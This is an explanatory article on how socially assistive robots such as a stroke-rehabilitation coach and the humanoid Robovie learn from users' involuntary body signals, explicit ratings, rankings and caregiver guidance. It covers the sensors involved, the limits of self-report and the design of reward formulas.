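# Involuntary body signals and emotional cues as feedback for socially assistive robots

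## Assistive robots, feedback and the signals of the body

A socially assistive robot helps people through social interaction, such as coaching or tutoring, rather than through physical force. Suppose one is coaching a man who has had a stroke as he puts magazines on a shelf with his weakened arm. He has slowed down, and the robot could move a little closer, give its next encouragement sooner, or suggest a lower shelf. He has said nothing, but sensors can register that he has leaned back, that his shoulders are tight and that his palms are damp. Since the 2000s, roboticists have tried to let robots use such involuntary signs to choose their behaviour.

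*Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues, 2007) described a wheeled robot that coached stroke patients as they exercised their weak arm. The robot was meant to support constraint-induced therapy, in which patients wear a mitt on the good arm for fourteen hours a day and practise with the weak one. For up to six of those hours, a therapist encourages them without giving physical help, but few patients can have a therapist to themselves for that long. The robot used a motion sensor on the patient's arm to decide when to speak. It gave praise when the arm was active and a reminder when the arm had been still for some time.

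Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2005) named the field in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* and placed it where assistive and sociable robots overlap. Socially assistive robots interact with people to produce measurable progress in recovery, learning or the like, rather than for the sake of the interaction, as sociable robots do. Their users include older people, patients recovering from a stroke or heart surgery, autistic children and school pupils, and a recent overview in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) also lists physical exercise, health habits and mental health as uses. These users differ greatly in what they need and like. Developers cannot realistically design a separate system for each of them, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out, so much of the adaptation has to happen after the robot has met its user.

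### The learning loop

A common way to fit a robot's behaviour to a person is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. The robot tries a behaviour, such as standing one metre away, and a program turns the person's response into a reward, a number that the robot learns to maximise. The robot then adjusts its policy, the rule or set of parameters by which it chooses its behaviour, so that well-rewarded behaviours become more frequent, and the process repeats.

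In the simplest version, the robot keeps a running estimate of the reward each behaviour brings. Suppose its estimate for a distance of one metre is 0.5 and the latest reward is 0.9. If the robot moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate rises to 0.54. The robot also has to try behaviours that it does not currently rate highest, because otherwise it could not discover that its estimates for them were wrong. A common method is to pick a behaviour at random a small fraction of the time. The drawback is that the robot has to test uncomfortable distances on people to learn which ones to avoid.

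Most behaviour has consequences that arrive later, and the full theory takes account of them. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that the robot maximises as a sum of future rewards with shrinking weights:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90% as much. Lower values, from 0.7 to 0.95, are more common where the robot and user take turns. The user's welfare enters the formula only through R, so if R is a count of smiles, the robot learns to do whatever produces smiles.

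A robot can also respond to a signal without learning from it. In the stroke coach, an idle arm triggered a reminder under a fixed rule that did not change with experience. When people notice an error, their own or a machine's, the electrical activity of the brain shows a characteristic change called the error-related potential. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews experiments that use this potential either to trigger a fixed response or to help the machine learn. In one experiment of the first kind, by Ferrez and Millán, two people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the program undid any step that was followed by an error potential. It recognised the potentials correctly about 80% of the time, enough to cut the share of wrong steps from about 30% to under 9%. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*,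 used the potential as a reward instead. With seven people and a simulated robot, their program detected the potentials with a balanced accuracy of 91% (the average of its success rates on errors and on non-errors), and the robot learned from them which action belonged to which human gesture.

Under a fixed rule, a sensor misreading causes one ill-timed reminder, but a misread reward changes the robot's policy and so affects its later behaviour too. Random misreadings should roughly cancel out over many trials, although they slow learning. If the misreadings tend to err in one direction, they bias what the robot learns.

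Both arrangements are closed loops, because the robot's reading of the user changes its behaviour during the interaction. Some systems fall between the two. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) discusses two robots that feed people. They help physically, so they are not socially assistive robots, but they face the same problem. One uses a motion sensor and a contact microphone in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and talking, and holds the spoon back until the user is ready. The other monitors the face, head and gaze for departures from the user's normal state and keeps recalculating how fast to approach and how near to stop, weighing comfort against efficiency and physical strain. In this second robot, the signals are more than a trigger because they adjust its settings during the meal, but it relies on a formula for comfort that its designers chose.

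### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an evaluation that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, button press, ranking or spoken comment. Implicit feedback is information about the user's evaluation that the robot infers from behaviour or body signals the user did not intend as a message to it. Akalin and Loutfi borrowed both terms from research on human-computer interaction. They describe explicit feedback as a clean number that reaches the robot through a button, screen or touch sensor, whereas implicit feedback is noisy and indirect, and its quality depends on the software that recognises it.

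They draw the line in a slightly different place. Their implicit group includes spoken praise, which a robot must also recognise before it can use it. In one of their examples, listeners rated each of a robot's jokes aloud, from "very funny" to "not funny". Those listeners were giving feedback deliberately. The question of involuntary signals requires separating the two kinds of feedback by intention, so the spoken ratings are explicit feedback.

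The implicit rewards in the survey vary widely, even leaving aside the spoken verdicts. Another joke-telling robot took its reward from laughter and smiles between the punchline and the end of the joke. A robot that read out sentences from scientific documents classified the listener's facial expression as dislike, neutral or like, for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A third learned how to interrupt a person who was reading. Its reward was based on the person's attention, estimated from the direction of face and body and from the voice, and its policy settled after two hours. Mitsunaga and colleagues' humanoid Robovie treated a visitor's shifts of position and gaze as signs of discomfort and tried to reduce them. Several robots used engagement, meaning involvement in the interaction, but measured it in quite different ways. One storytelling robot estimated it from body movement, while a tutoring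 robot for children used software that analyses faces.

Akalin and Loutfi found implicit reward to be the most widely used approach in social robotics, since users give these cues anyway, without extra effort. Their main reservation is that social cues change slowly, so a robot may go through many behaviours before the user's face shows anything the robot can learn from.

### What the sensors record

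An affective cue is an observable sign that people take to indicate an emotional state, such as a smile or a tense posture. A physiological signal is a measurement of bodily activity that usually requires a sensor on the skin.

Cameras or range sensors alone can record where a person stands, which way the trunk and head point and, with better equipment, where the eyes are looking. Software detects movements of particular facial muscles, such as the one that pulls up the corners of the lips and the one that lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes. A microphone picks up laughter, loudness and pitch.

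Electrodes on the chest record the electrical pulse of each heartbeat, which gives the heart rate and the variation in the gaps between beats. Two electrodes, typically on the fingers, measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better when the sweat glands are active. Researchers separate the slowly drifting conductance level from the brief peaks, or responses, on top of it. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that takes older people for walks, averaged heart rate over 30 seconds and skin conductance over ten, and counted the peaks in each ten-second window. Walking speeds up the heart, so the researchers also recorded the participants walking without the robot.

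Electrodes on the skin detect muscle tension as small voltages. They are usually placed over the muscles that furrow the brow and draw the mouth into a smile. *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025), a data set from people working alongside industrial robots, includes recordings from the trapezius of the shoulder. Skin temperature, often measured at a fingertip, depends on blood flow near the surface. *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025) notes that skin temperature lags behind the emotion and that body movement disturbs electrical recordings from the brain, heart and muscles.

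Brain potentials are voltages on the scalp, far weaker than those of the heart. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe the response to a machine's error as a small positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the result, a larger negative peak at about 250 milliseconds and a larger positive peak at about 320. No other signal in the list follows a single event so closely, but recording this one requires the user to wear electrodes on the head.

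### How involuntary the signals are

Position and gaze are involuntary only in the weak sense that people usually do not think about them. People can still step back or look away whenever they choose, and they can use signals they control to mislead a robot. One patient using the stroke coach, for example, found out that the robot sensed the arm and not the magazine, and made a game of raising an empty hand to get praise. The researchers had to count the magazines on the shelf to know who had done the exercise.

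People can easily smile at will. Observers distinguish genuine smiles from posed ones with 55% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the studies collected in *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* (2020). Psychologists long regarded wrinkling around the eyes as the sign of real enjoyment, but people can pose that too. In an experiment by Krumhuber and Manstead, described in *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* (2018), coders rated the posed smiles with these wrinkles as more intense than the spontaneous ones, at 3.37 against 2.85 on average. A smile can also mislead a robot when the person doesn't intend to deceive. *What Could a Body Tell a Social Robot that It Does Not Know?* (Küster and Kappas, 2014) mentions people who smile out of politeness, to encourage the machine to carry on, or to get through a painful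 moment.

The heart and sweat glands are harder to control. The best evidence is a meta-analysis of 78 studies by Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. Healthy adults watched unpleasant films or pictures, or went through something stressful, and tried on instruction to dampen or hide what they felt. This had small and very inconsistent effects on heart, skin and breathing measures, but medium-sized and much more consistent effects on frowning and the startle blink. So a person who wants to appear calm will probably control their frowning better than their sweating. But these participants were trying to manage an emotion. Fooling a sensor may be easier, because speech, irregular breathing and large movements all affect skin conductance.

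*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) presents error potentials as an attractive source of reward because they arise without prompting. But they tend to be smaller in people who only watch a device than in people who control it, so a bored user gives a weaker signal.

### From a sensor reading to a benefit

Most researchers translate such measurements into emotions using two scales that go back to the psychologist James Russell. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Stress, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal, while relaxation is pleasant and low in arousal. Roughly, facial muscle activity reflects valence and sweat gland activity reflects arousal. In an experiment by Sato and Kochiyama, summarised in *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing* (2024), people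 watched emotional film clips and rated their feelings. Activity in the frown and smile muscles correlated with the valence ratings and fingertip temperature with the arousal ratings, while tension in the trapezius muscle correlated with neither. Sources disagree about heart rate, which *Read My Face* (2020) links to arousal but Zaehringer and colleagues list among the measures of valence.

A robot that measures only arousal cannot tell delight from distress, so it needs other information as well. One system in Akalin and Loutfi's survey, the robot Brian 2.0, kept people company during a memory card game and estimated their arousal from a heart-rate sensor clipped to the ear. It combined this estimate with the state of the game. High arousal and no matching cards meant "stressed", low arousal and a match meant "pleased", and the robot's behaviour counted as a success if it moved the player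 out of the stressed state. This approach is sensible, but the label "stressed" depends on an assumption about how people feel when they are losing.

The heart rate served as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters but cannot be measured directly. Four links connect such a proxy to the purpose of a socially assistive robot: the sensor reading, the inferred state, the user's evaluation of the robot, and the benefit to the user. The example of the man at the magazine shelf can illustrate each link.

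A sensor records a rise in a user's skin conductance, and a program infers that he is tense. The reading itself may be wrong if he moved his hand. Programs that make such inferences, called detectors, usually learn from labels, which are judgements by the user or an observer that the detector is trained to reproduce. Accuracy is how often the detector agrees with its labels. Validity is whether a measure tracks the state it is supposed to stand for, and high accuracy does not guarantee it. If observers labelled every smiling patient as content, a detector could agree with them almost perfectly and still be wrong about the patients who smiled only to be polite.

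Even if he really is tense, he may not be objecting to the robot. It may have come too close, but the shelf may also be too high, his arm may hurt, or a telephone may have rung in the corridor. Only the first of these concerns the robot's distance from him, but a robot that treats tension as a reward signal for its choice of distance will learn the same thing from all four.

The last step is to infer the man's recovery from his evaluation of the robot. Feil-Seifer and Matarić warned in 2005 that a robot may appeal to its user without producing measurable progress, or produce progress without appealing to its user. The man may well be most at ease with a robot that always suggests the lower shelf, even though his arm may need to reach for the higher one to recover.

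## Why asking users for feedback falls short, and when it works

We could ask the man at the magazine shelf whether he minds how close the robot stands, but researchers who prefer involuntary signals have two complaints about asking. It is inefficient, because a learning robot needs many evaluations and every question takes time and interrupts the exercise. The answers can also be unreliable, because some users say what they think the questioner wants to hear and others find it hard to tell what they feel. These problems can occur separately, since a patient who answers truthfully may soon tire of the questions, and one who is happy to keep answering may say "fine" every time.

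### The cost of a hundred questions

If the robot needs about a hundred ten-second trials to learn a good distance, the trials take about 17 minutes. Asking for a verdict after each one adds about eight minutes, at five seconds per answer, and the man has to turn his attention from the shelf to the robot a hundred times.

More careful answers take longer. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a robot photograph forty people, mostly university students. In each session the robot performed twelve actions, such as telling a joke or turning its head away, in the course of taking three photos. The participants then watched a video of the session and rated every action for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment. Those who gave all three ratings for one action before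 moving on to the next took 279 seconds per session on average, or about 23 seconds per action. At that rate, rating a hundred actions would take almost forty minutes. Pressing a button is far quicker, but it doesn't show which aspect of the robot's behaviour the person liked.

Participants found it easier to remember what had happened when they rated the robot after every photo than when they waited until the end of the session. But they also tended to find the frequent ratings more disruptive, at 2.88 against 2.33 on a seven-point scale, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both scores are low, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had told everyone at the start to expect the interruptions. Patients might mind more if they were interrupted during an exercise.

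People also give less feedback over time. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam spent up to 15 minutes training a program to play a version of Super Mario, pressing one button to reward it and another to punish it. The amount of feedback rose at first and then fell steeply, even among visitors who could see on a leaderboard how their family and friends were doing.

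People may stop giving feedback because the learner is doing well, not just because they are bored. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers gave less feedback as the program approached the behaviour they wanted and almost none once it had got there. They resumed when it forgot something. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) explains this by suggesting that people judge an action against how well the learner is already doing. They may praise a clumsy move because it is an improvement, and later criticise the same move because the learner can now do better. A robot that treats feedback as a fixed score for the action will misinterpret both the criticism and the silence. Silence is especially hard to interpret, since the user may be satisfied, bored or out of the room. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) points out that people differ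 greatly in how often they give feedback and may leave before the learning is finished. In its experiments, earlier methods learned less well when the feedback stopped early.

Deliberate feedback can teach a program a lot. Before the museum study, one of the researchers took 12 games to train the Mario program to score 120 points. An ordinary reinforcement learning program, which had only the game's score to learn from, took about 500 games to do as well, and a more elaborate one took about 50. But the trainer was an expert who knew what the program needed.

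Whether feedback is worth the user's effort also depends on how often it is right. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) simulated trainers who gave a learner advice of varying quality. When the advice was right 95% of the time, the learner did about as well as with perfect advice, but at 80% it did about as well as with no advice. This learner followed all advice without checking it, so one that checked might be less affected by errors. Still, if one in five of a user's answers is wrong, the robot may gain very little from asking.

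### Pleasing the questioner

The problem is clearest with children, whom researchers often ask to rate things on a row of five faces, from very sad to very happy. In *Five Degrees of Happiness*, Hall, Hume and Tazzyman used such a scale with 71 children aged 9 to 11 who had tried two versions of an educational game. In one version, the children talked to a character by arranging icons, and in the other they chose sentences from a menu. The two versions got similar ratings, and no child chose a face below the middle one for either. But when the researchers gave the children gold stars to stick on the version they liked best, 55 stars went to the icon version and 5 to the menu version.

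The researchers then looked for a scale that children would use in full. When they replaced the saddest face with one that was only slightly unhappy, none of 23 children chose a negative face for anything, including homework. When the scale ended in a neutral face, four of 26 children chose it, all to rate homework. Children used the whole range only when the scale had five happy faces, from slightly to extremely happy, which was tested with a group of 29. That scale is fine for comparing two games, but it has a serious gap when used for a robot, because a child whom the robot has frightened has no way to report it.

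Hall and colleagues give several possible reasons for the high ratings. Children may not want to tell an adult that their system isn't great, even though the researchers had stressed that they wanted honest opinions. Children may also tick the first acceptable answer to finish the task, or they may like most things. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and a robot's designers would need to address each one differently.

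Age makes a large difference to how children rate things. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews two decades of work with a popular version of the faces scale. In one study, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 or 13 rated a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older ones. Ratings also depend on who asks. In another study, children gave fewer extremely positive ratings when they heard a woman's voice.

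*Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021) reviews 81 studies of how children report on their own health. It concludes that children under five cannot do so reliably, that those up to seven need a choice of two answers, and that those over eight can handle three. However, *Developing the draft descriptive system for the child amblyopia treatment questionnaire (CAT-Qol)* cites evidence that eight-year-olds can use five-point or even seven-point scales accurately. Small details of the scale can also shift the answers. In one study from the review, 78 children aged 5 to 13 rated their pain after surgery, and reported more pain when the face for "no pain" was smiling than when it was neutral.

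Adults can easily use a five-point scale, but they may rate a robot generously out of politeness, especially when they have just spent half an hour with it and its makers are standing by. The same politeness can affect their answers when the robot itself asks how it is doing. Adults can also be sincere and still mistaken about what they want. Some of the people who tried Robovie stated preferences that did not match how satisfied they were.

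### When feelings are hard to name

Researchers often doubt whether autistic users can report their emotions. In *Affect-Sensitive Computing and Autism*, Welch, Lahiri and Sarkar (2011) are cautious about self-reports, calling reliable ones a prime challenge of their work with autistic children. They turned to physiological signals partly because autistic children may express their feelings in unusual ways, such as by smiling when in mild pain.

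This difficulty is called alexithymia, which means trouble identifying and describing one's own emotions. Many autistic people have it, but many do not. *Emotional self-awareness in autism* (Huggins, Donnan and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies with 2,820 participants. In the studies that gave figures for severe alexithymia, 204 of 497 autistic participants (41.0%) scored above the usual threshold, compared with 25 of 508 others (4.9%). An earlier meta-analysis, *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019), put the autistic figure at 49.9%. It also discusses the hypothesis that the emotional difficulties people associate with autism come from co-occurring alexithymia. *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* gives higher estimates, 56% to 66%, for autistic adults at specialist clinics. It therefore makes sense to check whether an autistic person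 finds questions about their feelings hard, rather than disregard their answers because of the diagnosis.

Huggins and colleagues found no difference in emotional self-awareness between autistic and non-autistic children aged 12 and under. A gap appeared in adolescence and grew with age. Only seven of the studies were about children, so this finding could change, but it is evidence against assuming that autistic children are worse than other children their age at reporting their feelings.

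The evidence is also somewhat circular, because most of these studies used a questionnaire that asks people how well they know their own feelings, which people with poor insight may misjudge. Scores on the most common questionnaire also rise with depression and general distress, which are both common among autistic people. The real rate of alexithymia could be lower or higher than reported.

*Alexithymia in autism* shows how this difficulty can appear. When researchers asked how they knew they were happy, some autistic people pointed to things anyone could observe, such as "because I am laughing" or "because it's my birthday". If users work out their mood from their own laughter, their answer adds little to what a robot could detect with a camera. But measuring the body doesn't remove the need for reports. As Welch and colleagues acknowledge, the labels for an anxiety detector come from reports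 by the person or by observers, so errors in those reports end up in the detector.

With aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, the man at the shelf may know exactly what he feels but be unable to find the words or understand the question. Rating scales don't necessarily solve this. In a small study that Coombes and colleagues include, 26 children aged 9 to 12 marked their answers on a line. Those with typical language used the whole line, while 83% of those with a language impairment used only the ends. These children had not lost language they once had, so the result is only a hint about aphasia, but it suggests that a scale without words can still require verbal skill.

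Many people with mild or moderate dementia can answer a robot's questions consistently when the questions are short and about the present. "How did you like yesterday's session?" tests their memory, so "Shall I go on?" is easier for them to answer.

### Asking better

Young children, too, are better raters than their uniformly high scores suggest. In a study that Read and Horton describe, six- and seven-year-olds rated three products, for which adult experts had predicted one high score and two medium ones. The children's averages were 4.8, 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5. Practice may also help. In a study of a talking robot, researchers first let children rate ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe on the same scale, so that they had used the unhappy end at least once before judging the robot.

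Comparisons seem to work better than ratings. The gold stars showed a preference that barely appeared in the answers to eight rating questions, and young children in the amblyopia questionnaire study could put levels of severity in a sensible order. Comparing also makes it harder to be polite, because users can't praise everything. However, a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred option was any good.

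Changing who asks the question can also help. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* used a test in which a child has to predict what someone with outdated information will do. Young children often fail it, possibly because they wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious. Three-year-olds were about four times as likely to pass when the questioner was a robot that the researchers had introduced as slow, rather than a human. The effect may not carry over to questions about preferences, because unlike the test, they have no right answer. But a robot that plainly needs to be told things might get franker answers than an adult would.

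Language models have made it easier for users to give robots feedback. A user can say "not so close, and slow down a bit" without looking for a button, and the remark identifies two settings to change, which a rating of 2 out of 5 would not do. Robots should therefore need to ask fewer questions. However, language models do little to solve the problem of users giving polite answers they don't mean. A model can interpret the sentence "oh, it's lovely, dear" but has no way to determine whether the speaker is sincere. Users may also be more polite to a robot that chats charmingly than to one that beeps.

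### Learning from rankings

The most developed method for asking users fewer questions is to have them rank a few behaviours at a time. Three gestures can be ranked in six different orders, so one ranking gives more information than a yes or no. *Improving through Interaction* shows how a robot can learn from such rankings, using Blossom, a small table-top robot that expresses itself by moving its head.

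First, a program describes every gesture by a short list of numbers, its features. For Blossom, a neural network compressed 1,500 recorded gestures into six numbers each. The program then assumes that the user's liking for a gesture, its reward, is a weighted sum of the features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆f₆

The features f are known, and the weights w, which express this user's taste, are what the robot has to find out.

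People don't rank perfectly, so the method needs a model of their mistakes. If three gestures A, B and C have rewards a, b and c, the probability that the user puts A first is

P(A first) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)

and the same rule, applied to the two that remain, gives the second place. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the user puts A first 67% of the time and produces the full order A, B, C 49% of the time. With rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, that order comes up only 19% of the time, barely more than the 17% expected from pure chance. Rankings of gestures that the user likes about equally are therefore almost worthless.

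After each ranking, the program updates its belief about the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability that a user with those weights would have given this ranking. For example, one candidate might give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while another gives them 0, 1 and 2. If the user's ranking is A, B, C, the odds shift towards the first candidate by a factor of about 20.

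The remaining problem is choosing which gestures to show next. One approach, called information gain, picks those whose ranking should most improve the program's estimate of what the user likes. These gestures differ clearly from one another, but the current estimate rates them as equally good, so the user's answer shows which are better. This is efficient, but to the user the robot seems to learn nothing. The gestures it shows don't get better as the estimate improves, because ranking gestures that the user is already known to like would add little information.

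The second approach, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), picks gestures at random from a range around its current best estimate. After every ranking, it shifts that range towards the top-ranked gestures and widens it in the directions that have led to improvement. The gestures get better, but they also become more alike, which makes them hard to rank.

CMA-ES-IG combines the two. It draws many gestures from the same moving cloud, sorts them into one group for each gesture the user will rank, and shows the gesture at the centre of each group. The user sees gestures that improve over time and remain distinguishable. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* and tested it on 100 simulated users, who each gave thirty rankings of four behaviours. With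 eight features, the behaviours shown had an average reward of 0.75 for CMA-ES-IG, 0.69 for CMA-ES and practically zero for information gain.

In the later simulations, CMA-ES-IG learned the user's taste less accurately than information gain when there were four features. Its average agreement with the true weights, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88, against 0.93 for information gain. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG did better, averaging 0.52 against 0.37.

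Fourteen people, aged 19 to 32, then used all three methods to teach Blossom to look happy, sad or angry, and to teach a robot arm to hand them a marker, cup or spoon.

| Average score | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapts to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Place in final ranking (2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG's advantage over information gain in ease of use was not significant, but its other differences from the other methods were. As with the children and their gold stars, the ratings are close together, but the forced ranking is clear.

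These results measure only how the teaching felt. The researchers had no independent way to check whether the final gestures were the ones people wanted, and they pooled the results for Blossom and the arm because the group was so small. The participants were university students, who had to watch several movements, remember them and drag boxes into order on a screen. After a pilot study, the researchers added a place to keep a favourite because people needed a way to return to gestures they had seen earlier. Someone with dementia would find the task much harder. Watching the gestures alone would take ten minutes, with four five-second gestures in each of thirty rankings.

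Rankings suit choices that stay the same for weeks, such as the robot's voice, style of gesture or usual distance. The man could rank the options before the exercise begins, so nobody would have to interrupt him. But the robot can't learn from those rankings that his shoulder hurts more today than it did on Monday.

### Asking a therapist or caregiver

If the user can't or won't give feedback, someone else, such as a therapist, might rate what the robot does or correct it before it acts. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2024) compared learning from such guidance with learning from the user. The robot read out three, five or seven emotion words, and the player repeated the sequence by picking pictures on a tablet. The robot had to learn how long to make the sequences and what kind of encouragement to give. When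 it learned from the user, its reward combined the player's results with engagement, which a program estimated from video. Under guidance, a supervisor could replace a bad choice before the player noticed it.

Guidance is attractive because a robot that learns from its users makes its mistakes while interacting with them. Stolarz and colleagues ran a trial with six adults, none of them therapy patients, in which guidance seemed to produce the best engagement and scores. They say it would take a much larger study to confirm this.

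Guidance shifts the burden of answering from the user to a supervisor. The supervisor may have to stay involved for a long time before the robot's policy is good enough, even though the stroke coach was supposed to save therapists' time. To reduce this burden, Stolarz and colleagues let the robot practise on simulated players, which they built from recordings of real sessions and grouped by similarity. The robot then has to ask far fewer questions, but it starts out adapted to a type of player rather than to the individual user. The robot also learns the supervisor's mistakes.

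Feedback from other people leaves out the user's own view. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Tsoi and colleagues in which people who had interacted with a simulated mobile robot judged it differently from people who only watched recordings. Onlookers see much the same signs as a camera does, and users who hide their discomfort from the robot may hide it from their therapist too. A close relative may read the user better than either, but relatives have wishes of their own and, when tired, may approve of whatever keeps the user occupied.

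A therapist knows what the exercise is for, which the robot can't learn from the man's answers or from how much he sweats. If she prefers the higher shelf and he prefers the lower, a robot that averages their feedback into a single reward will learn to suggest a shelf between them, which neither of them asked for.

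## Robovie: learning distance and gaze from a visitor's movements

People constantly adjust their behaviour to each other, for example by stepping back from someone who stands too close or looking away from someone who stares. They are mostly unaware of doing this and find it hard to explain afterwards. For this reason, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid asking people questions. Their robot instead used what they called minute body signals to adjust how close it stood, how much it looked at the person, and how fast and how promptly it moved.

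The robot was Robovie II, a humanoid with a wheeled base, two arms and a movable head, from the Japanese research institute ATR. It played games and made small talk, so it was sociable rather than socially assistive, but a robot that coaches stroke patients also has to choose its distance and gaze. The researchers published a fuller account of the experiment in a journal in 2008.

### Where the reward came from

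The signals that would count as comfort had to be chosen in advance, and the choice drew on an earlier experiment at the same institute. In *Numerical Analysis of Body Movements on Human-Robot Interaction* (2003), Kanda, Imai and colleagues had 26 students spend ten minutes each with a Robovie. Twelve infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the students and the robot to within about a millimetre. Afterwards the students rated the robot on five seven-point scales, such as good to bad and interesting to boring, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

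Students who made more eye contact with the robot tended to give it better scores, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The cameras could not follow the eyes, so eye contact here meant that the student's and the robot's heads faced each other. Moving the arms in time with the robot, for example by copying its exercises, had a correlation of 0.54 with the score. Walking about had a correlation of −0.32, so students who moved around more tended to like the robot less. With 26 people, a correlation had to reach 0.33 to be statistically significant, and that threshold is lenient because it tests for a relation in one direction only. The evidence was therefore fairly good for gaze but weak for walking about.

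Mitsunaga and colleagues built their reward from these two signals. They left out the arm movements, possibly because they were too rare to be useful. On average, the students had moved in time with the robot for only eight seconds out of ten minutes, so most short stretches of interaction would have contained no such movements.

A more serious difficulty is that all these correlations compare one person with another. They indicate that people who like the robot face it more, but a robot can learn from this signal only if the same person faces it more when it behaves better. The first can be true without the second. In the 2003 experiment, outgoing students walked about less and also rated the robot more highly, so part of the link between standing still and liking the robot may come from temperament, which the robot can't change by standing somewhere else.

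Kanda and colleagues tried to apply their results from moment to moment. They combined seven body measures into a formula for the student's opinion of the robot, computed it for every instant of the recordings and averaged it over each of the robot's behaviours. Doing exercises scored highest, followed by offering to sing, while pretending to be asleep and tickling scored near the bottom. This ranking is believable, but it partly reflects how the formula was designed, because the formula raises the score when people copy the robot's arm movements, and exercises invite them to do so. The researchers doubted that a robot could keep people's good opinion for long by always switching to the behaviour with the highest score at that moment, and thought it might sometimes have to include behaviours with low scores.

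### Six settings and one reward

Robovie II had ten behaviours, each lasting about ten seconds. It could ask the person to hug it, shake its hand or touch it; ask where they came from or whether they thought it was cute; play rock-paper-scissors or a pointing game; swing its arms in an exercise; make a short speech of thanks; or just look at the person.

People want different distances for a hug and a speech. In a preliminary test, eight people stood where they thought right for each behaviour, and the researchers used the results to sort the behaviours into three groups, called intimate, personal and social. The names come from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who put the intimate zone at up to 45 cm from the body, the personal zone at up to 1.2 m and the social zone at up to 3.5 m. Robovie's three starting distances were much closer together, all within Hall's personal zone. Perhaps people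 keep less distance from a robot no taller than a child.

The robot learned six settings for each person:

| Setting | What it controls | Starting value | Size of a trial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate distance | Gap between the foreheads, for example in a hug | 50 cm | 15 cm |
| Personal distance | The same gap, for example in a handshake | 80 cm | 15 cm |
| Social distance | The same gap, for example in a speech | 100 cm | 15 cm |
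| Gaze | Share of each five-second cycle in which the robot looks at the person's face | 70% | 10 percentage points |
| Waiting time | Delay between speaking and moving, as when it asks for a handshake and then holds out its hand | 0.17 s | 0.3 s |
| Speed | Pace of the gestures, with 1 as the designers' original | 1.0 | 0.1 |

After each behaviour, a program computed the reward:

R = −0.2 × (millimetres moved) + 500 × (share of time facing the robot)

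The first part penalized the person's movement. The program smoothed out small, quick swaying before adding up the distance, so it counted only steps and shifts of position. The second part counted the person as facing the robot when their head pointed within ten degrees of its face.

Suppose a woman moves 1,000 mm during a handshake and faces the robot 60% of the time. The reward is −200 + 300 = 100. Next time, the robot stands closer, and she moves 1,500 mm and faces it only 50% of the time. The reward falls to −300 + 250 = −50, which is some evidence for standing further away again. Then the robot speeds up its gestures. She moves 1,000 mm and faces it 90% of the time, so the reward is −200 + 450 = 250, the highest of the three. The reward would be the same whether she was watching because she was fascinated or because the speed of the robot's arms alarmed her.

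The numbers 0.2 and 500 make the two signals count about equally. In the 2003 experiment, a typical difference between two students was roughly 280 mm of movement and ten percentage points of eye contact in ten seconds, which the formula would turn into 57 and 52 points. But gaze had predicted the students' opinions much better than movement had, and it got about twice the weight (0.48 against 0.23) when Kanda and colleagues fitted all their measures together. The reward therefore gives movement more weight than the earlier data justify.

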